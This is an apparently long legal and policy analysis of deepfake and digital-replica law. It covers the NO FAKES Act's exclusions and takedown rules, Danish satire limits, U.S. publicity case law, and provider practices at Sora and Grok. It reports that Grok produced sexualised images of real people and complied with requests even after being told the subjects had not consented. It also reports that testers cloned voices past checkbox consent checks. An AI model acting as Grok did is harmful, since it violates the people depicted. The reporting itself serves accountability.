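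A "parody" caption could help show that the satire was genuine from the start, and it is not one of the disclaimers that the bill rejects as a defence.

The bill also excludes a "fleeting or negligible" use. This clearly covers a recognisable face that crosses a crowd scene for a second. Neville might also have relied on it, since the cloned lines took up less than a minute of a two-hour film. But the bill sets no time limit, and a use only has to be fleeting or negligible, not both. A three-second forgery in which a candidate admits to taking bribes is therefore arguably excluded as fleeting, even though it is far from negligible. Courts could avoid that result by comparing the replica with the whole work, since the replica makes up all of a three-second post.

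The last exclusion lets a publisher advertise material that qualifies under the others, if the replica is relevant to the material's subject. A trailer for a film about an actor's life can show his replica. A paving company could not use this exclusion to put the mayor's pothole speech in a commercial, because the commercial would advertise asphalt, not exempt material. The company might argue that the commercial is itself a parody, but the advertising exclusion would have little purpose if every funny advertisement were already exempt.

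None of the five exclusions covers sexually explicit conduct. A documentary about deepfake abuse could describe a forged sexual video, but showing the explicit part without the victim's permission would expose the film-maker to a claim.

### Denmark's limit on dangerous satire

Denmark missed the planned July start for its ban on publishing realistic imitations of people without consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the government put forward a new bill in October and that Culture Minister Zenia Stampe hopes it can take effect at the turn of the year. The bill still needed parliament's approval then, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

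The ban in the earlier draft did not cover imitations that were mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. This exception did not apply to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill has a similar exception and limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

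A satirist might mock a health minister by having her replica recommend a dangerous home remedy. If viewers might follow the advice, the satirist could need the minister's consent under the Danish rule, even if the satire is sincere. S. 4591 has no such limit, although a judge who read "public interest" narrowly could reach the same result. The Danish rule is clearer about what makes satire unlawful, and it puts a harm test inside a consent-based law. Its weak point is the word "misinformation", which politicians often use for criticism they dislike. The requirement of serious danger should protect most jokes if courts take it literally.

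### Zacchini, Hustler and the Three Stooges

*Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* is the only case in which the U.S. Supreme Court has ruled directly on the right of publicity. Hugo Zacchini's act was to be shot from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. In 1972 a reporter filmed it at an Ohio fair after Zacchini had asked him not to, and a television station showed the whole flight of about 15 seconds on the evening news. In 1977 the Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station from having to pay, because broadcasting the entire act threatened the economic value of a performance that people paid to see. The majority noted that Zacchini wanted payment and was not trying to stop the broadcast.

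*Zacchini* is hard to apply to replicas because a replica is not a recording of a performance. If the station had generated a realistic copy of the same flight, it could have hurt ticket sales just as much. But if it had shown a replica of Zacchini flying over the Grand Canyon, it would have used his face and reputation without copying any act he had performed. The decision does not establish whether a state could hold the station liable for that.

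*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) helps satirists much more. In 1983 *Hustler* printed a parody Campari advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

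The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that political cartoonists had always tried to wound their targets, and that a test of outrageousness would let jurors punish speech they disliked. A public figure must therefore prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice, the standard from *Sullivan*, to recover for the distress caused by such a parody.

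Hustler Magazine v. Falwell offers limited help to the maker of a replica, for two reasons. Falwell's claim over the use of his name and picture had already failed at trial, so the Supreme Court never considered whether satire defeats a likeness right. The decision also relied on readers knowing that the advertisement was a joke. A realistic video can look like real footage even when its words are absurd, and the Court did not have to decide how the law applies when a reasonable viewer sees only an unlabelled clip.

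California has a test specifically for likenesses, which its Supreme Court set out in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). The company that owned the rights to the Three Stooges had sued an artist for selling T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of them. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. It praised the artist's skill but ruled that he needed permission because he had added nothing significant beyond a literal portrait. The court thought Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might well pass the test because they commented on fame itself.

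An exact replica's literalness seems to count against it, but the court also said the added element could be factual reporting, fiction, lampooning or social criticism, so a satirist could leave the mayor's face unchanged and still add something by writing her speech. Later courts have disagreed about what to consider. In 2011 a California appeals court let the band No Doubt sue over a video game because the game's avatars were realistic copies of the band doing what it was famous for, performing rock songs. In 2013 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning in the college athletes' case, but a dissenting judge would have considered the game as a whole.

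Olivia de Havilland sued over a television series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her without her permission. In 2018 a California appeals court ruled for the producers, holding that a living person has no right to control or veto a film-maker's portrayal of her. But viewers could see that Zeta-Jones was playing a part, whereas a replica would have made de Havilland herself seem to be in the series. A court might find that a replica takes more from her than a film-maker needs to tell her story.

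### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris that combined real footage with a clone of her voice. The voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that Joe Biden had finally exposed his senility. Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without that label, and X counted more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in such an "ad" should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over both, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee, X and Rumble later brought their own challenges.

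AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, in much the same sense as in *Sullivan*. For content about candidates, the ban covered the 120 days before an election and applied if the content was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Both candidates and people who received the material could sue. Satire was lawful if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated for satire or parody.

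The label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls's video already contained large text, so a label of the required size would have filled the screen unless he removed his captions, and it would have covered the pictures. Announcing the joke at the start would also have spoiled it for many viewers. The size requirement made little sense as a way to prevent deception, since a smaller label would have given viewers the same information.

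Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, leaving only a disclosure rule for audio-only material in force. He found that the law restricted speech because of its content, so California had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. In his view, California had not done so, because candidates could reply to a false video and sue for defamation under existing law. In August 2025 he ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

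AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label other material. The law exempted satire and parody, but platforms would still have had to decide what qualified, and they could have been sued if they left too much online. Mendez ruled in favour of X and Rumble under section 230 and did not decide whether the law violated free speech.

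The two rulings therefore have different implications for other states. A legislature could try to save a law like AB 2839 by narrowing it to forgeries that viewers are likely to believe and requiring a smaller label. Changing the label would not have saved AB 2655, because section 230 protects the platform regardless of what the post contains. A trial judge issued both rulings, so they do not bind courts elsewhere.

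S. 4591 would not have required the Harris video to carry a label. Kohls would have had a good argument that it was bona fide parody. Musk's repost is a harder case because he removed the clearest sign that the speech was fake, though he did not claim it was real.

### The Senate dispute and the Los Angeles videos

In committee, the Democrat Alex Padilla shared Republicans' free speech concerns about S. 4591, Roll Call reports, although he also thought the bill had improved substantially. When Cruz blocked the bill in September, he asked whether it might cover satire from The Onion or AI-generated material of the kind President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it would not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams, according to Raw Story, citing Politico. Cruz told her he was happy to work with her.

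AI videos attacking Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles are a useful test of the two senators' positions. The videos promoted Spencer Pratt, a television personality who ran for mayor in 2026 and lost. Scher (2026), in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop*, takes his loss as evidence that such videos attract views but not votes. Raw Story's account of the September exchange does not mention Pratt, but realistic videos that ridicule an elected official are close to what Cruz was describing.

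The bill's text supports Blackburn on the likely outcome of a lawsuit. A plainly stylised video of Bass would not be a digital replica, because it would not be highly realistic. A realistic video that mocked her record should qualify as commentary or satire, even if it came from a rival's campaign, but an invented confession that viewers were meant to believe should not qualify.

But the text supports Cruz on the burden of defending satire in court. The bill is much broader than a law against scams, because it covers every unauthorised replica unless an exclusion applies. A satirist who loses must pay the other side's legal fees, while one who wins can recover their own only if the court finds that the claim was not brought in good faith. Bass could therefore sue in good faith, lose, and still leave a satirist with large legal fees. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues in Roll Call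 that the penalties also give platforms a financial reason to remove lawful material. Users could contest a removal, but the platform would not have to restore the video.

Congress could address much of Cruz's objection without abandoning the right. For example, it could let satirists who win recover their legal fees, or require the person depicted to show early in the case that an ordinary viewer would think the video was real. The second change would add a harm test to the bill, but only for political and satirical speech.

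### The mayor and the dead actor

The tests agree on the mayor's video more than on the film about a dead actor.

| Test | Mayor thanking the potholes | Replica of a dead actor in a film about his life |
|---|---|---|
| *Zacchini* | Little relevance, because the video copies no performance | Matters if the film reproduces a complete act that audiences would pay to see |
| *Hustler* | Protects the satirist from a claim for distress if a reasonable viewer would see the joke | Little relevance, because the dead cannot claim for distress |
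| *Comedy III* | Probably protects it if the court counts the invented speech as well as the face | Probably protects the film as a whole, but a recreated performance is riskier |
| S. 4591 | Excluded as satire | Excluded unless viewers think he took part; cloned songs have a further limit |
| Danish satire exception | Applies unless the video is dangerous misinformation | Does not help if the film is an admiring biography |

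Suppose the satirist changes one line so that the mayor also announces that a damaged bridge has reopened. Someone who hears only that line might drive onto the bridge. The Danish exception would probably no longer apply. In the United States, the satirist could still argue that the whole video was obviously a joke, and S. 4591 gives a court no clear way to treat the dangerous line differently. The Danish limit is better here because the satirist can still ridicule the mayor's neglect of the roads without giving drivers false safety information.

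For the actor, the result depends on how the studio uses the replica. In an ordinary dramatic scene, audiences should understand from a caption and the date of the actor's death that he did not take part. But if the studio generates a grainy home movie and places it among real ones, even viewers who know that he is dead may mistake it for archive footage. S. 4591 would then require the heirs' permission unless the clip was fleeting. The studio could avoid this requirement by marking the invented footage on screen, and could then tell the story even if the heirs disliked it.

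Recreating the actor's most famous stage monologue in full is harder to justify. The film is still a biography, and an honest caption would keep it within the bill's exclusion. But people might watch that scene instead of a licensed recording of the original, which is the kind of loss that persuaded the Court in *Zacchini*. A short extract would show audiences why he was famous without replacing the performance.

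## Who is liable: the user, the host or the model provider

Suppose a man asks a video generator for a realistic clip of a singer insulting her fans and posts the result on a social network. The singer could try to sue him, the network that hosts the clip, or the model provider, the company that offers the generator. The man may be anonymous or have no money. The companies can pay, but neither decided to depict her. S. 4591, the NO FAKES Act, therefore has a different test for each. The user's liability depends on what he knew, the host's on whether it had received a complaint, and the provider's on what its tool is for.

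### The user who publishes

The man who posted the clip is most to blame. Under the version of the bill now before the U.S. Senate, he would owe the singer at least $5,000 for each work containing the replica. A court could add punitive damages if he acted maliciously or knew he was breaking the law. Someone who shared the clip innocently could avoid liability by taking it down as soon as they learned the singer never authorised it.

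If the singer does not know who posted the clip, she can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the network to identify him. She must attach the complaint she sent to the network and swear that she will use his name only to protect her rights under the bill. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge first considering whether the clip might be satire. This would help victims of anonymous forgers, but a mayor could use the same procedure to identify a critic.

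### Tools made to copy particular people

A model provider would be liable for supplying a tool that meets any one of three conditions, if it knows or deliberately avoids knowing that the tool does so:

- the tool's primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people
- the tool has only limited commercial value for anything else
- the provider, or a partner acting with its knowledge, markets the tool for that purpose

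All other tools get a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for what others do with its service if it meets certain conditions. A company that sells a general video generator would not be liable merely because its customers publish unauthorised replicas, even if it could have blocked them cheaply. It would not have to check anyone's consent to qualify.

The test works well for software that targets one person, such as a small add-on file that makes a downloadable image model reproduce a particular actress. Someone who shares such a file without her permission would probably be liable, while the company that released the underlying model would not. A website that hosts the file among many others would have to remove it after a complaint. A site that exists mainly to distribute such files would lose the bill's protections for hosts.

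The test works badly for a "nudify" app that can undress anyone in a photograph. The company behind it can argue that the customer, not the company, identifies a particular person by uploading a picture. A court could count whoever appears in the picture as "specifically identified", but then the phrase would exclude very few tools. The English and European bans on nudification tools avoid this problem because they depend on the kind of image a tool produces.

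A 2026 Minnesota law bars sites and apps from letting users generate realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can seek damages, CBS News reports. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in July, arguing that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

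On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, without deciding whether it violates free speech. He reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court has put the law on hold, so it may not be enforceable at present.

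### Tennessee and China

Tennessee's ELVIS Act also makes toolmakers liable, but only if their tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The word "function" lets a court consider what the software does as well as what its maker intended. Marketing is not a separate ground for liability, so a general voice generator with one advertisement promising celebrity clones would be at more risk under the federal bill.

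Tennessee has no express safe harbour for general tools. The federal safe harbour would not protect a provider from claims under Tennessee law, because it only blocks claims under the federal act. The federal act would not preempt Tennessee's ELVIS Act, so a provider would have to comply with both.

China also puts a duty on providers of general tools. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or altering media with AI, have applied since 10 January 2023. A provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person whose face or voice it is and get that person's separate consent. The man who made the clip of the singer would see this prompt before making it, while S. 4591 would apply only once he published it.

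Chinese rules require providers to prompt users to get permission, but not to verify users' claims that they have it. A user can lie when ticking the box, but he can then hardly claim that he didn't know he needed permission. The rules also require providers to verify users' real identities, which makes dishonest users easier to find but takes away political satirists' anonymity.

### When the provider publishes the output

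The safe harbour in S. 4591 protects a company from liability that arises "by virtue of" supplying a tool. If the company puts the singer's replica in its own advertisement, it has itself published the replica, so the safe harbour should not protect it. If it only delivers the clip privately to the man who asked for it, it has probably not made the clip available to the public.

Many cases will fall between these two, such as an app that generates clips and also shows them in a public feed. The bill does not settle whether the company behind such an app is a host. The company could point to the bill's definition of user-uploaded material, which includes anything placed on a service "at the direction of" a user. The singer could reply that the company's own model made the clip and its software promoted it.

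If the company counts as a host of user uploads, it becomes liable only after a formal notice or a court order, but it also has to block later copies and could owe up to $750,000 per work if it neglects its duties. If it does not count as a host, any reliable information that the clip is unauthorised could make it liable. It would then normally owe a fixed sum of $25,000, which it could avoid by removing the clip promptly. Congress could resolve the uncertainty with one sentence saying whether generated material counts as a user's upload.

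### What section 230 protects

Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what their users post, has an exception for intellectual property law. A clause in S. 4591 classifies the bill as such a law, so a host could not use section 230 as a defense against a claim under it. Without that clause, many hosts could safely ignore the singer's complaint.

Courts disagree on whether section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers state likeness laws. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the exception to a newsreader's claim under a state right of publicity. The appeals court that covers California had limited it to federal intellectual property in 2007. A singer who sues a host under the ELVIS Act could therefore face a section 230 defence in one court but not in another.

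Model providers have a weaker claim to section 230 than hosts do, because their software creates the material. When Judge Mendez struck down California's 72-hour removal duty for election deepfakes, he said that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. A company whose model generated the video could not easily say that. A user who types one sentence does not supply the face, the voice or the movement, which weakens the company's possible argument that the user's request determined the content.

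One court has accepted part of this reasoning. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to help create fraudulent advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter report that the court held section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools had "literally" generated the images and text. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge assumed the allegations were true and that the ruling does not bind other courts.

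Lawsuits over Grok could clarify who is liable. In January, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that it was an open question whether a generative model is a creator or only a host. Two months later, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*). In other cases, the parties have been arguing over where to hold the trial. xAI wants to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). In July, a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of another woman's case to Texas (Mealey's, 2026, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*).

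### Notice, removal and counter-notice

For hosts, S. 4591 relies on notice and takedown, in which a host removes material after receiving a complaint in a set form. The bill adapts this procedure from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which has governed online copyright complaints in the United States since 1998.

The singer first sends a signed notice to the agent the network has registered with the Copyright Office. In it she identifies herself and the clip, says where to find it, and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exclusion, such as the one for satire, applies. To keep its safe harbour, the network must remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and promptly notify her and the man who posted it. The bill does not set a deadline in hours.

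A network built on user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier unique to that material. The network chooses the fingerprinting technique. The simplest is a hash, a string of characters calculated from the exact contents of a file, but changing a single frame produces a different hash. More tolerant techniques catch edited copies, though they might also catch a news report that shows the clip to debunk it. This duty does not cover copies that were already online when the network processed the notice, so the singer has to report each of them. The network does not otherwise have to look for replicas.

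The man who posted the clip can contest the removal. According to Manatt, open-internet groups criticised earlier versions of the bill for giving him no formal way to do so. He must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, provide his address and telephone number, and explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. He must also accept a federal court's jurisdiction. If the network decides to restore the clip, it first sends the singer a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. If she sues, the clip must stay down or come down again.

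Donaldson (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the network restores the material if nobody sues within 14 days. The bill's wording is weaker because it applies these steps only if the network "opts to replace" the material. The DMCA gives hosts a better reason to restore material, since a host that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against a claim by the user. The DMCA also accepts an electronic signature on the counter-notice and does not require a notary.

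These rules would be hard on the satirist who made the pothole video. Suppose the city votes on 3 November and the mayor sends a notice on 22 October. Even if the network removes the video that day and the satirist finds a notary the next morning, the network cannot restore it before 6 November, three days after the vote, and the mayor will have received the satirist's address.

The bill penalises false notices and false counter-notices equally. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important point, or fails to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies, owes $25,000 or the resulting losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. This should deter a politician's lawyer from sending notices without watching the videos. It will not deter a mayor who sincerely but wrongly believes that a video mocking her is not satire. The satirist has more reason to worry, because a careless counter-notice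 could cost him five times the $5,000 he would owe for the video itself.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Hosts already have a stricter duty for sexual images. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). Platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find the copies, but Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of this term is unclear.

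The act's short removal deadline is easy to defend, because a forged nude can spread through a school in an afternoon. But the act has no counter-notice process and no specific penalty for false requests, and it protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith. If a rival falsely reports an adult performer's own pictures, the act gives her no way to have them restored.

Victims cannot sue a platform under this act, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC (2026) reports that it opened a complaints website on the day the duty began and sent warning letters the next day to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It objected that the companies had no process for requesting the removal of images on their platforms, which is a failure in their role as hosts, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In its template for these letters, the FTC states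 that they are not a formal finding that a company broke the law.

### What a host risks by keeping a video up

Under S. 4591, a host that receives a notice has to decide whether keeping the video up is worth the risk. Suppose the mayor complains about the pothole video, and the network thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find it unlawful. The table shows the network's expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the amount it would owe if it lost. In the third row, the amount owed includes $100,000 towards the mayor's legal fees.

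| What the network does | Amount it would owe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the video | Nothing under the bill | $0 |
| Keeps it up, with good-faith status | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Keeps it up, with good-faith status, and pays the mayor's fees | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| Keeps it up, without good-faith status | $750,000 | $75,000 |

A host without good-faith status owes $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, so a video reaches the $750,000 cap after only 150 displays. That status depends on a good-faith effort to carry out all the host's duties, including removal after notice, so keeping the video up might itself endanger it. A host that honours thousands of notices and rejects one after careful review has a good argument that it qualifies, but the bill has no provision confirming this.

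The network usually gains little from any one video. If the pothole video will earn it $50 in advertising and every complainant sues, removing the video is cheaper than keeping it up whenever the chance of losing exceeds 0.2% ($50 divided by $25,000). But many complainants will not sue. If only one in 20 does, the threshold rises to 4%, which is still below the 10% in the example. Legal fees would lower the threshold.

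Under the bill, a host with a registered agent owes only the depicted person's actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that the material was not a digital replica. This limit would help a network that took a video for a cartoon or for genuine footage, but not the network in the pothole example, which knows that the mayor is a replica and believes that the use is satire. The limit also does not cover a reasonable belief that the depicted person gave permission.

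### Will hosts remove too much?

Critics such as the EFF and NetChoice expect these incentives to make platforms remove lawful speech, while Senator Blackburn denies that the bill threatens it. Raw Story reports that Senator Coons called it the "most baked" AI bill in Congress after hearings, technical advice and committee votes. The sponsors can also point to the exclusions, the new counter-notice and the penalty for false complaints. These are improvements, but none of them penalizes a host for removing a lawful video.

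Copyright offers the best available comparison. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. It judged nearly 30% of the sampled requests to be of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Online services reported that users rarely sent counter-notices. These figures describe requests, not wrongful removals, and automated systems sent most of the requests. Replica complaints may be fewer, but they could be harder to judge, because a host can compare a film with an alleged copy but cannot tell from a video whether the person in it consented.

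Penalties may also make model providers more cautious. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before Judge Frank's September ruling on the law. A provider that fears a penalty of up to $500,000 might block harmless edits of swimwear photographs along with the abuse the law targets.

Congress could reduce the pressure on hosts by extending the relief for reasonable mistakes to cover mistakes about the exclusions. If the network reasonably believed that the pothole video was satire and a court disagreed, it would owe only the mayor's actual losses, which might be nothing. A host would get no such protection for a forged confession that no reasonable person could mistake for a joke.

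## What model providers do now

No US federal law requires companies that provide general image or video generators to check whether the people depicted consented, and S. 4591 would not change that. Model providers have therefore written most of their own rules. An opt-in rule blocks a person's likeness until that person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person or their estate objects. Many voice-cloning services rely on the user's statement that they have permission. Some image generators block only harmful content, such as nudity, whether or not the person depicted consented.

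An opt-in requirement is the provider policy closest to a consent-based law, and a ban on harmful content is the closest to a harm-based one. Under an opt-out policy, people have to watch for replicas of themselves. A declaration takes a user only a few seconds to make, whether or not the user is honest.

### Sora, from launch to closure

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos first made a "cameo", a one-time video and audio recording that verified their identity and captured their likeness. They had to follow a series of instructions while recording, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), and the app did not accept uploaded photographs with people in them.

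The user then decided who else could use his cameo. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that he could withdraw access at any time, and that he could see and delete any video that included him, even other people's drafts. He could also set preferences, such as always wearing a fedora. Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, sued over the name, and OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

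These terms were better in one respect than a licence under S. 4591, which gives people no right to end a licence early. But people with a cameo chose who could use it and did not approve each scene in advance. A woman who gave a friend access might learn what he had made only when a draft appeared. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, reports that the boxer Jake Paul called himself the "first celebrity NIL cameo user" (NIL stands for name, image and likeness). Users soon made videos of him giving make-up tutorials.

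OpenAI also tried to block living public figures who had not made a cameo, but at launch it allowed historical figures. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his estate asked the company to block "disrespectful depictions", as Winsome Marketing recounts. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, Robin Williams. On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that Sora would pause all depictions of King, and that other estates could ask for the same.

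The dead therefore had an opt-out, which worked for the King estate because it has lawyers and a famous name, but a less prominent family would first have had to discover the videos. The pause also went further than S. 4591 would. King died in 1968, so under the bill his estate could hold the federal right until 2038 if it registered and kept renewing, but honest documentaries would still be exempt. Sora's pause had no such exemption, although OpenAI acknowledged in the joint announcement that there are strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures.

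Clips with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, a living actor who had not opted in, appeared soon after the launch. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October they issued a joint statement with OpenAI and the main talent agencies. In it, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. United Talent Agency, one of the signatories, had earlier demanded "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" for artists (MPR News, 2025).

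OpenAI's written rule already required Cranston's consent, but OpenAI failed to enforce it. To apply an opt-in rule to everyone, a generator has to recognise people who never enrolled. A filter can easily block Cranston's name, but it will have trouble catching a request for a bald chemistry teacher who makes drugs in the desert, which may produce Cranston's face without naming him.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day and 24 September as the end of access for outside developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes OpenAI as short of computing power and wanting to concentrate on business products, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would work on simulation for robotics. The consent rules therefore do not seem to have been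 the reason for the closure. OpenAI has promised to delete users' Sora data permanently after any final period for exporting it. That should include the cameo recordings, but it cannot affect clips people have already downloaded.

### Grok and other people's photographs

xAI's chatbot Grok had no comparable consent check. In late December 2025 users of X found that they could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), from a European research group, found that 95% of the posts addressing Grok were replies to other people, and that simple requests worked without any trick. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but a bikini is not pornography.

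*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two estimates of what Grok produced, one by the *New York Times* and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. AI Forensics made a third estimate.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted from 31 December to 8 January |
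| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their definitions, since the *Times* counted only women while the Center also counted men and children. None of the three measured consent. The Center did not see the original photographs or the requests, according to a report carried by Newswav, so its total includes pictures people made of themselves and of people who do not exist. But most users were probably not editing photographs of themselves, given the high share of replies in the AI Forensics sample.

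The Center estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from 101 in its sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) turns the estimate into "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding in two ways, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the Center's definition included swimwear, which the law does not always treat as abuse material.

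X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users, on 8 January according to the *Times*. The number of images fell sharply, but a subscription fee does not show that the woman in the photograph agreed. A week later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

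The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters finding that Grok produced sexualised images even after users told it that the subjects had not consented. Reuters reporters submitted ordinary photographs of themselves and each other, and Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. When it complied despite being told there was no consent, Grok offered less protection than a consent checkbox, which users without permission have to lie to get past.

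In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic adds that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

### Regulators after Grok

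Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, but decided three weeks later that xAI, which made the generator, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could therefore examine only how X handled the pictures as a platform. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows no provisional finding so far. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

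The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that X's January statements about its new restrictions were misleading (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The AI company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" and that explicit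 images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok.

The attorneys general are using a law against deception because that is the law available to them. Virginia mainly argues that the companies deceived consumers about safety, so the state does not have to prove that any particular woman refused consent. A company that had made no promises about safety would be harder to sue on that ground.

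### A ticked box or a spoken statement

Voice-cloning services have a simpler problem than Sora had with Cranston, because the user has to supply a recording of the voice, and the provider can ask for proof of consent at that point. In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six of these companies in which its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio.

| Company | What it asked for | Result |
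|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box confirming the right to clone the voice | Researchers made the clone |
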